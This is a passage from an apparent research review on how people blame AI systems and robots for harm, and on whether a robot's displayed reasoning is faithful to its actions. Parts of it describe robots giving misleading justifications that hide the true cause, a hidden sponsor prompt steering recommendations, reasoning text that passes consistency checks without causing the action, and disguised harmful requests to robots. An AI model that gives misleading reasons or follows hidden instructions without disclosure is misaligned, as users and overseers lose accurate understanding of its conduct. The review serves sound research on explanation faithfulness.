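Mara and colleagues considered two reasons why explanations might lead people to blame the AI less. An explained system might seem less like an agent with a mind of its own, or people might feel that the explanation had given them a chance to spot the error, which would make it harder to use the AI as a scapegoat. If the second reason were right, people should also blame themselves more, but the first study didn't clearly find that they did.

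The second study, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately and didn't replicate the result. Average blame of the AI was 4.72 without explanations and between 4.53 and 4.62 with them. Showing people similar mushrooms raised self-blame from 4.61 to 4.95, but the increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Each group had only about 125 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the first.

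In both studies, the explanations covered only the mushrooms in the photographs. Participants saw no explanation for the mushroom that poisoned the friend, so they could not check it for a warning sign. Their ratings may therefore reflect a general impression of the app more than a judgement about that error. A robot's transcript, by contrast, covers the instruction that led to the harm.

In the second study, people blamed themselves (4.74) and the AI (4.63) most, then the developers (4.27), then the friend who ate the mushroom (3.70). Those who thought they could have recognised the mistake blamed themselves slightly more (r = 0.17), which fits the Path Model's idea of capacity. People who blamed the AI more also blamed its developers more (r = 0.63). Blame of the AI was unrelated to self-blame (r = 0.01). If people had been using the AI as a scapegoat, those who blamed it more should have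 blamed themselves less.

### What the robot knew and what it intended

Other researchers have used vignettes, short written stories that state what happened and sometimes what each party knew. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compares a person, a group and a robot, each of which either knew or didn't know that an action was risky. The action either caused harm or didn't. Participants thought the action was about equally wrong whoever did it, but when it caused harm, they blamed the robot less than they blamed the humans.

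Oddly, they also blamed the robot less when harm followed than when none did. The p-values were 0.047 when the robot knew of the risk and 0.078 when it did not, so the effect may not be real. Still, the results suggest that researchers should ask separately whether an action was wrong and whether the robot is to blame for it.

Several studies have found that people blame a machine more if it seems more autonomous. NC State describes an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan in which 164 participants usually blamed the robot if they believed it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it. According to a press summary on Scimex, *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people blamed AI systems more for real transgressions if they thought the systems had humanlike minds. However, *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people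 gave more responsibility to partners, human or machine, that seemed to have less agency.

Evidence is mixed on whether people blame humans less when they blame a robot more. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), 347 people read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more they blamed it and the less they blamed its human user. In the three experiments in *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed a machine more if the description called it an "autonomous robot", but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much either way. In the mushroom study, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, which also suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of blame to share out.

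People may blame a system less when they keep the humans behind it in mind. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who mentioned the developer or user when they explained their judgement of an AI system blamed the system less. This is only a correlation, and the researchers' attempt to change how autonomous the system seemed didn't work. A robot could easily show who had chosen a setting, for example "Dessert for everyone: set by the kitchen manager". Researchers could then test whether that changes whom people hold responsible.

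The wording of a display may also influence blame. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven vignette experiments on "mentalistic" descriptions, which attribute mental states to whoever acts. When the stories included such descriptions, people held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but didn't rate the bad ones as more intentional. When a human acted, people rated both responsibility and intention higher for bad consequences.

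The researchers then removed the mentalistic descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, and the pattern reversed. People saw more intention in good consequences than in bad ones, and gave more praise for them, whether a robot or a human had acted. The paper suggests that people default to charitable explanations if the story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. Because the question changed too, the reversal can't be attributed solely to removing the descriptions.

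The kitchen robot could describe its overridden order in either style. "I knew about Anna's allergy, but I wanted everyone to have dessert" sounds like a confession. "Allergy record: nuts. Active goal: dessert for everyone" gives the same facts about the software. The first version could make a badly ranked list of goals look like callousness in the robot, and draw attention away from whoever ranked the goals. Designers who want people to judge the cause correctly should probably use the second.

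### When a robot refuses an order

A robot that recognises a bad order can refuse it, but must then say why. Scheutz and colleagues argue that the robot should first check whether the speaker has the authority to give the instruction, and whether the robot can and should carry it out. It can then give the real reason for refusing. That reason may be an explanation, which describes a cause such as a weak arm motor, or a justification, which appeals to a norm such as not hurting people.

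People often give vague reasons for what they do because they want to avoid embarrassment. They are protecting what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "face", the good standing that a person claims in front of others. Scheutz and colleagues point out that a robot has no such standing to lose, so it can plainly admit that it failed or didn't understand. They don't want it to recite everything in its software, because a listener could miss the one relevant reason among the details.

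Their own robots run on DIARC, a software architecture that can examine its own components to find the cause of a fault. In four demonstration dialogues, autonomous robots refuse commands and briefly explain why. The dialogues show that such refusals are technically possible, but the article doesn't test how people judge them.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people which reasons they wanted a robot to give for refusing a command that was both wrong and difficult. In their videos, someone tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The 97 participants first read that pushing was somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing was nearly impossible. Each of them then saw three of the nine commands, watched the robot refuse each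 one in four ways, and picked the refusal they preferred.

| Reason in the preferred refusal | Number of choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
| No reason, just "I cannot do that" | 20 | 7% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4% |

Nearly nine times in ten, people wanted the robot to give the moral reason. They were evenly split on whether it should also mention its abilities. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action affected their choices. Some felt that mentioning failure weakened the moral point, and one said the robot's ability to throw things "should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or hoped people would be less likely to ask again if they heard that it would fail.

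Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that participants already knew the robot's limits, so the information about its abilities told them little. Someone who didn't know those limits might conclude from a purely moral refusal that the robot could throw the cup. Participants also considered every request at least somewhat wrong, rating even the empty-cup request 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show which refusal gives people the most accurate idea of the robot.

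A refusal can also reveal the recognised instruction. Suppose someone asks the robot to show Gabbie the coffee, but the recogniser returns "throw" instead of "show". A bare "I cannot do that" would leave the speaker puzzled. "It would be wrong to throw coffee at Gabbie" reveals the error, but it also accuses the speaker, in front of everyone, of a request they never made. The robot could avoid the accusation by saying, "I heard 'throw the coffee at Gabbie'. I won't do that because it could burn her. Did I hear you correctly?"

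A robot can do harm by refusing an instruction, as when Anna needs her adrenaline injector and the robot won't fetch it because its rules forbid handling medicines. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found that people blame robots more for failing to act than for acting in a moral dilemma. In their stories, acting saves several people but kills one. Fetching an injector harms nobody, so people might judge the refusal even more harshly.

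A moral justification can soften people's judgement of whatever the robot does. Hanson and colleagues describe experiments by Malle and Phillips (2023) on robots that receive instructions in moral dilemmas. Robots that justified their actions by citing a norm kept people's trust and received less blame. Robots that correctly explained what caused their actions, but cited no norm, did not get this benefit. A company that only wanted to reduce complaints might therefore program its robots to cite norms even when the real cause was a technical fault, such as a broken microphone.

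### Trust can stay high for good or bad reasons

In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 participants carried out a virtual mission with a robot that departed from what they expected. Their trust held steady if the robot explained the deviation and fell if it did not. This is the closest experiment to the case of the overridden order, and it suggests that an explanation could keep people trusting a robot that disobeys them. Whether they should depends on the robot's reason. A blocked corridor is a good reason to take another route, but the idea that everyone should have dessert is a poor reason to give Anna the cake.

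Extra information doesn't always affect trust. In the debate about the footbridge dilemma in *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, a screen with additional information made the robot seem more competent, but not warmer or more like a being with a mind. Impressions of its warmth and mind changed between the start and end of the debate with or without the screen. People's trust was related to how much these impressions changed, but not to the information on the screen. The displays of an inferred goal that helped people steer a robot arm also had little reliable effect on trust.

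Competence may be the easiest of these impressions for a screen to change, because a robot that displays more information looks better informed. But a robot could look more competent while arguing badly, and the debate had no correct answer to check its arguments against, so the rating can't show whether people had become better at judging them.

### What carries over to a robot in the room

A vignette tells readers directly that the robot knew of the risk, while someone in the kitchen has to notice a line of text on the robot's display, understand it and believe it. At best, then, vignettes show how people would judge a robot if its display had worked perfectly.

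The mushroom app also differs from a robot in that it only gave advice. In the story, the user made the final decision and handed over the mushroom, which may be why people blamed themselves at least as much as the AI. A person who instructs a robot doesn't carry out the action, and may have left the room by the time it happens. People might well blame themselves less then, but no one seems to have tested this with a misheard instruction.

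Experiments with physical robots have had conflicting results on whether people blame the robots at all. *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (University of Washington, 2012) describes a study in which people did a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. A humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted the items they had found and refused them the money. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame.

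Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*. In their experiments, a Nao robot described a runaway trolley as if it had been there. It said it had let four people die when it could have flipped a switch and sacrificed one, and admitted that this was wrong. People who watched the robot in online videos were somewhat willing to punish it, especially if it seemed to lack emotions. People who met it in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish it.

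Who was harmed may help explain why these results differ. Robovie cost the participants money and contradicted them in person. Nao told a story about strangers, and most people would realise that no trolley had hit anyone. The robot's physical presence may matter less than whether it has wronged the person judging it. Anna, who is ill, might judge the robot quite differently from a visitor who only reads about it.

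People probably ask the Path Model's questions, such as who caused the harm and who could have stopped it, whether the agent is an app, a character in a story or a machine in the kitchen. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to be the same across agents, and even the mushroom result was not replicated in a second study with the same app.

### Can a display shift blame onto the speaker?

People who treat a transcript as a record of what someone said may blame the speaker for the recogniser's mistake. Suppose 100 people who know about Anna's allergy give the robot an instruction about the cake. Ninety-eight say "don't give Anna the walnut cake", and two leave out the "don't" by accident. If the recogniser drops the "don't" 5% of the time and otherwise makes no errors, it will produce "give Anna the walnut cake" about seven times, twice because the speaker left out the word and about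 five times because the recogniser did.

An onlooker who believed the transcript would wrongly blame the speaker in five of those seven cases. If the recogniser dropped the word only once in 200 times, most such transcripts would be accurate and blaming the speaker would usually be right. These numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of a transcript as evidence against the speaker depends on the recogniser's error rate, which few onlookers know.

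At the museum in Paris, the man who spotted Pepper's "laver" error blamed it on the woman's quiet voice, although he didn't know the cause. People with accents or speech impairments would be especially exposed to such blame, since a recogniser may get their words wrong more often however carefully they speak.

A display can also put blame on the speaker by making it look as though they could have prevented the harm. Suppose the robot showed "Give Anna the walnut cake" for three seconds before setting off. Its manufacturer could argue that the speaker saw the error and let it pass. In the Path Model's terms, the display seems to give the speaker capacity, but it does so only if they were looking, could read the words and knew how to stop the robot. A confirmation question is stronger evidence, because the speaker has to answer it. But someone who answers 30 such questions a day will sometimes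 say "yes" out of habit, and the robot's designers could have foreseen that.

Companies have an interest in who gets blamed. UNC's *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* reports researchers' warning that robots could take the blame for harm and so shield the people and companies that program and direct them. A misleading transcript could also shield companies by drawing blame to the user. Lee and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", where a machine's decisions make it unclear who should answer for the harm, and a "retribution gap", where the victims want to punish someone but no suitable person exists. It is tempting to fill either gap by blaming the nearest human, who is often the person giving the robot instructions.

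Protecting speakers by hiding what they said would be a mistake. Some people give bad orders, and a few will falsely claim that the robot misheard. Without a record, the blame might fall on the robot's owner, or on a colleague, as it did with the hospital nurses.

Labelling the transcript "I heard" instead of "You said" would help, because it attributes the words to the recogniser rather than the person. The robot could also store the recogniser's confidence with the transcript and note whether it asked for confirmation. Only an audio recording could reliably show whether the robot misheard or the person gave a bad order, but storing recordings of everyone in a kitchen is a serious intrusion. One compromise would be to delete the audio after a few minutes unless something goes wrong, and to let both the speaker and the company listen to any recording that is saved.

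### A better judgement or a milder one

Many of these studies report whether average blame rose or fell, which can't show whether people judged better. In the first mushroom study, people blamed the AI less when explanations were given, although its advice was just as wrong without them. That could be an improvement if people had been blaming the AI too much, or a mistake if they had been blaming it the right amount.

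An experiment could use all three versions of the cake accident. Suppose onlookers see either no display or one of two displays, then rate from 1 to 7 how much they blame the speaker. The ratings below are invented.

| Case | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bad order, speaker knew of the allergy | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Overridden order | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3 |

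Both displays reduce average blame by the same amount. Display A makes people more lenient with everyone, perhaps because a polite robot puts them in a better mood. Display B helps people distinguish a mishearing from a knowingly harmful order, so they blame the speaker who gave the harmful order more than they would without the display. The results would favour Display B in a study that included only the mishearing, but would make it look harmful in one that included only the harmful order.

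People can reasonably disagree about whether the second speaker deserves a 5 or a 7, but it is much harder to defend blaming someone who said "don't" as much as someone who knowingly said "give". Researchers can therefore check the order of the ratings without settling how much blame is right. They can also first ask participants what the speaker said, what the recogniser returned, what the robot had on record about Anna, and who could have stopped it in time. The researchers would know the answers because they set up the accident.

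The same test should cover the manufacturer and whoever chose the robot's settings. If a display helped people clear the speaker of blame but left them blaming only the robot that handed over the cake, they would overlook the people who could prevent it from happening again.

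## Can people rely on the reasoning a robot displays?

If the kitchen robot's screen showed "Everyone should have dessert" when it served Anna the walnut cake, people would probably take that to be the cause. This would have been fairly safe with R5, because its programmers wrote its plan by hand and its monitor showed the same plan that the software was carrying out. A robot that runs on a large neural network may have no such plan to show. It can generate a sentence that gives a reason, but something else may have produced the movement.

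Displayed reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose a robot picks up a white cup and displays "The white cup came out of the dishwasher, so it is the clean one." This may be true of the cup even if the robot would have picked up whichever cup was nearest. In that case, someone who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the robot to choose a clean cup when a dirty one is nearer.

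### How a robot generates text before it moves

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes two models that work together. One, the orchestrator, takes in images and words, interacts with the user, makes a plan and determines when each step is finished. It sends instructions in ordinary language to the other, a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot.

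The report's example is a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses suitable clothes, and sends instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks each instruction into steps that take a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. It can break these into simpler motions, such as "close the gripper". It generates these steps and motions as text and adds them to its own input before it produces any movement, so they can influence the movement much as the user's words can.

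In one demonstration, a humanoid called Apollo packs objects into a white bag. When a water bottle slips from its right hand and lands near its left, the next line of text is about picking it up with the left hand, so a reader would know what the robot was about to try.

The text also improves the robot's performance. In tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, the robot got further when it generated text first. The developers attribute this to the model's skill with language, which lets it turn a complicated request into simple commands that are easier to translate into movement.

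Google also presents the text as a way to make the robot's decisions more transparent, because the model explains its thinking and "shows its process" (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*). The technical report adds that people can use the text to predict the robot's next steps, and that this improves trust and safety. It bases these claims on "qualitative evidence" from its experiments. The demonstration with the bottle supports the claim about prediction, but it doesn't show how often the text is accurate or whether the text helps users judge the robot better.

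Google has released two more generations of these models in 2026. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced models that let robots "reason through every movement". *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the new orchestrator, which talks to people and makes plans, while a separate action model controls movement. Neither announcement describes a way for people near the robot to see its reasoning. Google's developer page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, lists "thinking" as a supported feature and text as the model's output, so a robot maker could show some of that text on a screen.

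*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the newest action model, which dates from November, as more dexterous, reliable and safe. A Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid sorted car parts with a 96% success rate. The orchestrator tracked the work, and the new model controlled the arms and hands.

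A display would need to separate what the robot is doing now from what it will do next, because the orchestrator that Hansen and Xu describe can plan the next step while the robot is still performing the current one. This avoids awkward pauses, but a screen that always showed the latest text might display "Take the cup to Anna" while the arm was still choosing between cups.

The model's estimates of its own progress can also be wrong. When Google asked it which fifth of a task a video frame came from, it was right 57.4% of the time. The other models in Google's comparison did worse, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. But a progress bar based on these estimates would often be wrong, even if it accurately displayed what the model had estimated.

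Because the work is split between two models, designers can display the instruction that the orchestrator sends, which is an actual input to the action model, much as the transcript was for Pepper's chatbot. If the kitchen robot's orchestrator sends "pick up the white cup", showing that sentence reveals part of the real process, whatever reasoning led to it.

The displayed reasoning still doesn't guarantee that the robot will move correctly. In Google's tests of the 1.5 models on long tasks, the overall failure rate was 22%. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, misjudging when a step had ended for 4, and the action model's failure to complete a step for the other 9. Someone reading the instructions might have caught a bad plan, but would have seen nothing wrong in the third group until the robot moved.

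### Text that helps and text that explains

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. The clothes-sorting result shows that the text was functional. It would count as functional even if generating it helped only by giving the network more computation, and the wording made no difference.

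In their own experiments, a self-driving car's model generates text and then a path for the car to follow. In one example, a fallen tree blocks the lane. According to the text, the next lane is clear and the line between the lanes is dashed, and the car changes lanes. If the text is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the picture.

We can write the usual arrangement as two steps:

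P(text, movement | input) = P(text | input) × P(movement | text, input)

The input is what the model receives from its cameras and other sources. The last term contains the input as well as the text, so the model can ignore the text and work out the movement directly from the camera image. In the strictest kind of faithful model, each stage would depend only on the one before:

input → description of the scene → justification → chosen manoeuvre → movement

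In such a model, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the text would always make the car turn right. Foutter and colleagues consider this requirement impractical to train on directly, so they use a weaker one. They check whether five pairs of stages are consistent: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. A faithful model should pass all five checks, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is faithful.

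They first looked at whether better driving comes with better reasoning. They used two versions of Alpamayo, an open driving model, one of which had received extra training that rewarded good results. An annotator compared the two versions' reasoning texts for 200 driving scenes and judged whether each text fitted the scene. The version with extra training was most likely to steer more accurately than the other when its text was also better. But it often steered more accurately when neither text fitted the scene, and even when the other version's text was better.

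This result suggests that the model can improve without relying on its text. But extra training could instead have taught the model to produce better movements from the same text, in which case the text would still matter.

Next, the team trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to carry out the five checks. Its training labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The team then used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward to train a driving model, which they compared with models trained with other rewards. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, which did not appear in the training data.

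| What the training rewarded | Error in the path (lower is better) | Justification fits the path | All five checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond copying examples | 6.12 | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Rewarding only accurate paths made the text more consistent, but it still failed at least one check in more than half of the scenes. Adding Pinocchio's checks raised the pass rate by 18 percentage points and increased the path error by about 4%, but nearly four texts in ten still failed a check. Gemini also scored these final results, so part of the improvement may reflect what Gemini scores as consistent.

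The hardest test used 66 of the German scenes. Gemini edited a danger into each picture, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, and then evaluated the models' responses. The model trained with Pinocchio chose a suitable path in 31.8% of scenes and mentioned the danger appropriately in 18.2%. It did both, with text that correctly explained the path, in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. The 1.6-fold improvement that Foutter and colleagues report is a difference of about five scenes to three.

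By the same percentages, the best model steered suitably in about 21 scenes, but in 16 of those its text did not properly explain the path. A passenger who judged the car by its text would have thought it had missed dangers that it was in fact avoiding. The opposite also happened. In one scene with a cyclist, a model trained only for accurate paths produced text about slowing down but a path that sped up.

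These were planned paths for recorded or edited scenes, so no car drove them and no passenger read the text. A household robot would make different errors at different rates. But it could have the same basic weakness, because the equation above applies to any model that generates text and then chooses a movement while it can still use the camera image.

### Making a robot do what its text describes

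In the case of the car that sped up, the text and the movement did not match. Developers can try to prevent such mismatches while the robot is running. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated robot arm that generates a short plan, a list of what it has done and its next step. In one example, the robot had to put a tin of alphabet soup and some butter in a basket. The text correctly named the soup as the next object, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

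Their method, SEAL, adds three steps between the text and the movement:

1. The robot's model proposes ten different movements for the same line of text.
2. A simulation predicts how each movement would end.
3. A separate vision-language model compares the predicted final picture with the text and answers yes or no. The robot carries out the first movement that gets a yes.

On familiar tasks, the text was nearly always right and most failures came from the movement, so SEAL had many failures it could fix. It succeeded in 94 to 97% of attempts at these tasks. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it beat the alternatives by up to 15 percentage points. When the researchers changed the background and the camera angle, its success rate fell to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next best method's.

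The results come from simulation, where the software could test each movement in a copy of the same simulated world. A robot in a real kitchen would have to predict the outcome with a learned model or a digital replica of the room, and either could be wrong. The checking model also makes mistakes, such as when something hides the gripper from view. If none of the ten proposals matches the text, there is no suitable movement to choose.

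Wu and colleagues address a lack of faithfulness, by which they mean that a robot's action may not achieve what its text describes. With their method, if the screen reads "Pick up the white cup", the arm is more likely to go to the white cup, so a speaker who wanted something else can object in time. But the method doesn't examine why the model chose the white cup, so, like SHRIMP's check on the gripper, it can't detect a misheard instruction.

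### Why a match doesn't prove that the text caused the action

A robot's displayed text and its movement may agree only because both follow the camera image. Imagine two robots that nearly always display "Pick up the white cup" and then do so. In one, the text steers the arm. In the other, one part of the network describes the nearest cup while another part reaches for it. An observer can't tell them apart by watching, but could do so by changing "white" to "green" in the text just before the arm moves and checking whether the arm still reaches for the white cup.

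| Robot | Text matches the movement, left alone | Arm follows the text after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Text steers the arm | 95 times in 100 | 95 times in 100 |
| Text and arm both follow the camera | 95 times in 100 | 5 times in 100 |

In SEAL, the text affects what the robot does because the checking model compares each proposed movement with it. If someone changed the text to "green" before the check, the robot would reject movements that ended at the white cup, even if the network that proposed them had ignored the text. Only the line about what to do next has this effect, and any reasons given for that line could still be irrelevant.

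The reasons a robot gives need to be tested separately. Someone could change the earlier sentence to "The green cup came out of the dishwasher" and let the robot generate the rest. If the robot still concludes that it should pick up the white cup, the sentence about the dishwasher was probably not the reason. If it switches to the green cup, the sentence affected its conclusion, at least in that situation.

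Such tests have limits too. An altered text may be unlike anything in the robot's training, so the robot could respond oddly just because the text is unfamiliar. A text can also have a partial influence, deciding which cup the robot chooses only when the camera image doesn't strongly favour one. Developers would need to repeat the test in many scenes and report how often the movement follows the altered text.

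Training a model to pass consistency checks could even make unreliable explanations harder to detect. The model can pass by basing its movements on its text, or by getting better at describing movements it has already selected. Both would raise the scores that Foutter and colleagues report, and they acknowledge that a perfectly consistent text can accompany a movement that does not depend on it. If training removes obvious mismatches without making the text a cause of the movement, people will lose a sign that the explanation is unreliable.

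### How visible reasoning affects readers

Whether people can rely on displayed reasoning depends as much on who is reading it as on whether it is faithful. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI adviser's reasoning helps people decide when to overrule it. In an online study, 752 people played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for every correct one.

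In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, one for the candidate's education and one for experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more towards the right answer than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The other participants saw either a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning, which appeared word by word so that they would read it.

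| Measure | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, knowing more than it did | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People sensibly relied on the AI less once they knew a rating that it didn't have. But those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less, even though they knew the rating was missing and nothing in the reasoning could have made up for it. Brief reasoning was about as persuasive as extensive reasoning.

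Agreeing with the AI isn't always a mistake, so the gain in accuracy is the more important result. This gain is the accuracy in the later rounds minus the accuracy in the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. A higher starting point would shrink the gain even if everyone ended up equally accurate. The experiment shows that people who saw reasoning benefited less from what they knew, but this comparison alone doesn't show that their final decisions were worse.

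In the kitchen, the speaker also knows that they asked for the green cup, and the robot doesn't. "The white cup came out of the dishwasher, so it is the clean one" is a good argument about which cup is clean. A speaker who follows it may feel that the robot has thought the matter through, and forget that they never asked for a clean cup. The reasoning would be faithful and valid but would still draw attention away from the mistake, which happened before the reasoning began.

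The effect might be weaker here, because people are usually surer of what they asked for than of what a personality rating implies. It might be stronger for someone who only half heard the request and can't tell whether the robot got it right. Showing "I heard 'take the clean cup to Anna'" would help both this listener and the person who made the request more than showing the argument about the dishwasher. If the robot also shows its reasoning, it should put the recognised instruction first.

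A second experiment, *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), examined how visible "thinking" changes people's impressions. Participants told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. Before giving advice, the chatbot showed one group five seconds of text about being supportive and understanding. A second group saw text about relying on expert knowledge, and a third saw neither.

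People described the chatbot with the supportive text as warm and caring, and the one with the expert text as competent and trustworthy. Without either text, it seemed less warm and less interested in them. The researchers had used the same prompting to generate the advice in all three groups, so people were partly judging the chatbot by its description of itself. One sample of the expert text described the chatbot's guidance as grounded in psychological studies, but its advice did not come from a more scientific procedure than the advice in the other groups.

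Text of this kind is closer to a statement of values than to reasoning, and nobody could check it against the advice as they can check "pick up the white cup" against the movement of a robot's arm. Still, it shows how a robot could seem more trustworthy without becoming more reliable. "I always consider everyone's safety" might reassure Anna about the cake even if the software had not checked her allergy record.

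Neither experiment tested a robot. The participants were hiring managers and chatbot users, who had time to read and no moving machine to watch. People near a robot can compare its text with its movements, which may make them more critical, but they may also be too busy watching its arm to read the text.

Cox and colleagues also describe a system by Pang and others that let people edit a model's reasoning as well as read it, which made them feel more in control. On a robot, editing would be useful if the text controls the movement, because the speaker could replace "white" with "green" and the arm would move to a different cup. If the text doesn't control the movement, the edit would do nothing, and people would find out only when the robot brought the wrong cup.

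### Instructions the speaker never gave

A robot's reasoning may also depend on instructions from someone else. Developers usually give a language model a prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that it receives along with the user's words and that users don't normally see. Hansen and Xu mention that Google is sharing examples of how to configure and prompt its orchestrator. The robot's owner may add rules, and other people in the room may also speak to it.

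Suppose the speaker asks for the green cup, and this time the robot hears every word correctly but still brings the white one. The table shows some instructions that could be involved.

| Source | Instruction | What a transcript of the speaker's words reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | "Take the green cup to Anna" | All of it |
| Ben, across the room | "Give her the white one" | Nothing |
| The owner | Keep the green cups for guests | Nothing |
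| The developer | Stop if a person comes too close | Nothing |
| The orchestrator | "Pick up the white cup" | Nothing about the white cup |

A screen that showed only "take the green cup to Anna" would be accurate, but it would probably mislead people about why the robot took the wrong cup. They would see that the robot had transcribed the request correctly and conclude that it can't tell green from white. Next time they might point at the cup or describe it in more detail, which would not help because the owner's rule would still apply.

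The developer's safety rule could cause a different misunderstanding. According to Hansen and Xu, the new orchestrator stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. Someone who knows only what the speaker said may think the robot has frozen halfway through its task and walk over to see what is wrong, which keeps it from starting again. If the robot displayed "Stopped because someone is close", they would know to step back.

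When several people are in the room, it can be unclear whose instruction a robot is following. If its screen shows "Give her the white one" without a name, someone who said something else may think the robot misheard them. The words may have come from Ben, who may not even have been talking to the robot. Pepper probably made that kind of mistake when it reacted to Tom's muttering. A useful display would show whose words the robot acted on, for example "Ben: 'Give her the white one'". Models that use a speaker's voiceprint could help supply the name, but they could also attribute Ben's request to Anna.

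The instruction may also come from another robot. Parada's July announcement describes robots that communicate and share a task. If one robot receives a request in the kitchen and a second fetches the cup, the person beside the second robot needs to see the instruction that the first robot sent, since its wording may differ from the original request.

A hidden prompt can also make displayed reasoning misleading by omission. For example, a hotel robot's prompt might tell it to recommend a sponsor's almond biscuits. When a guest asks what would go well with tea, the robot displays "Almond biscuits go well with tea" and brings some. The biscuits are there, the reason is sensible and the action fits it, so the robot could pass checks like those of Foutter and colleagues. The guest would still be wrong about why they got almond biscuits, because the displayed text left out the most important cause,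 which was the instruction in the prompt.

Developers have some good reasons not to show a prompt in full. It may be long, and knowing the exact wording of a safety rule could help someone get around it. People try to disguise harmful requests as ordinary ones, and in November DeepMind published a test with hundreds of such requests for robots. 凤凰网 reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the orchestrator released in July. When a disguised request succeeds, a transcript may look harmless to everyone else in the room.

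But a robot can name a rule's source and effect without quoting it. If it says "Can't do that: safety rule set by the manufacturer", people can tell that rewording the request or speaking up is unlikely to help. Keeping the sponsor's rule secret is harder to excuse. Guests would want to know about it because it would make them trust the recommendation less, which is also why a company might prefer to hide it.

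The robot should show only the standing instructions that changed what it did, because people won't want to read all of them each time they ask for a cup. To find these instructions, developers could have the robot rerun its planning software with one instruction removed before it moves. Suppose it chooses the white cup in nine runs out of ten with the owner's rule and in one out of ten without it. The rule clearly matters, and the screen could show "Heard: take the green cup to Anna. Using the white cup because green cups are for guests (owner's rule)." If removing the rule changes nothing, the robot can leave it off the screen. The extra runs take time, so a robot might do them only when its plan differs from the spoken request.
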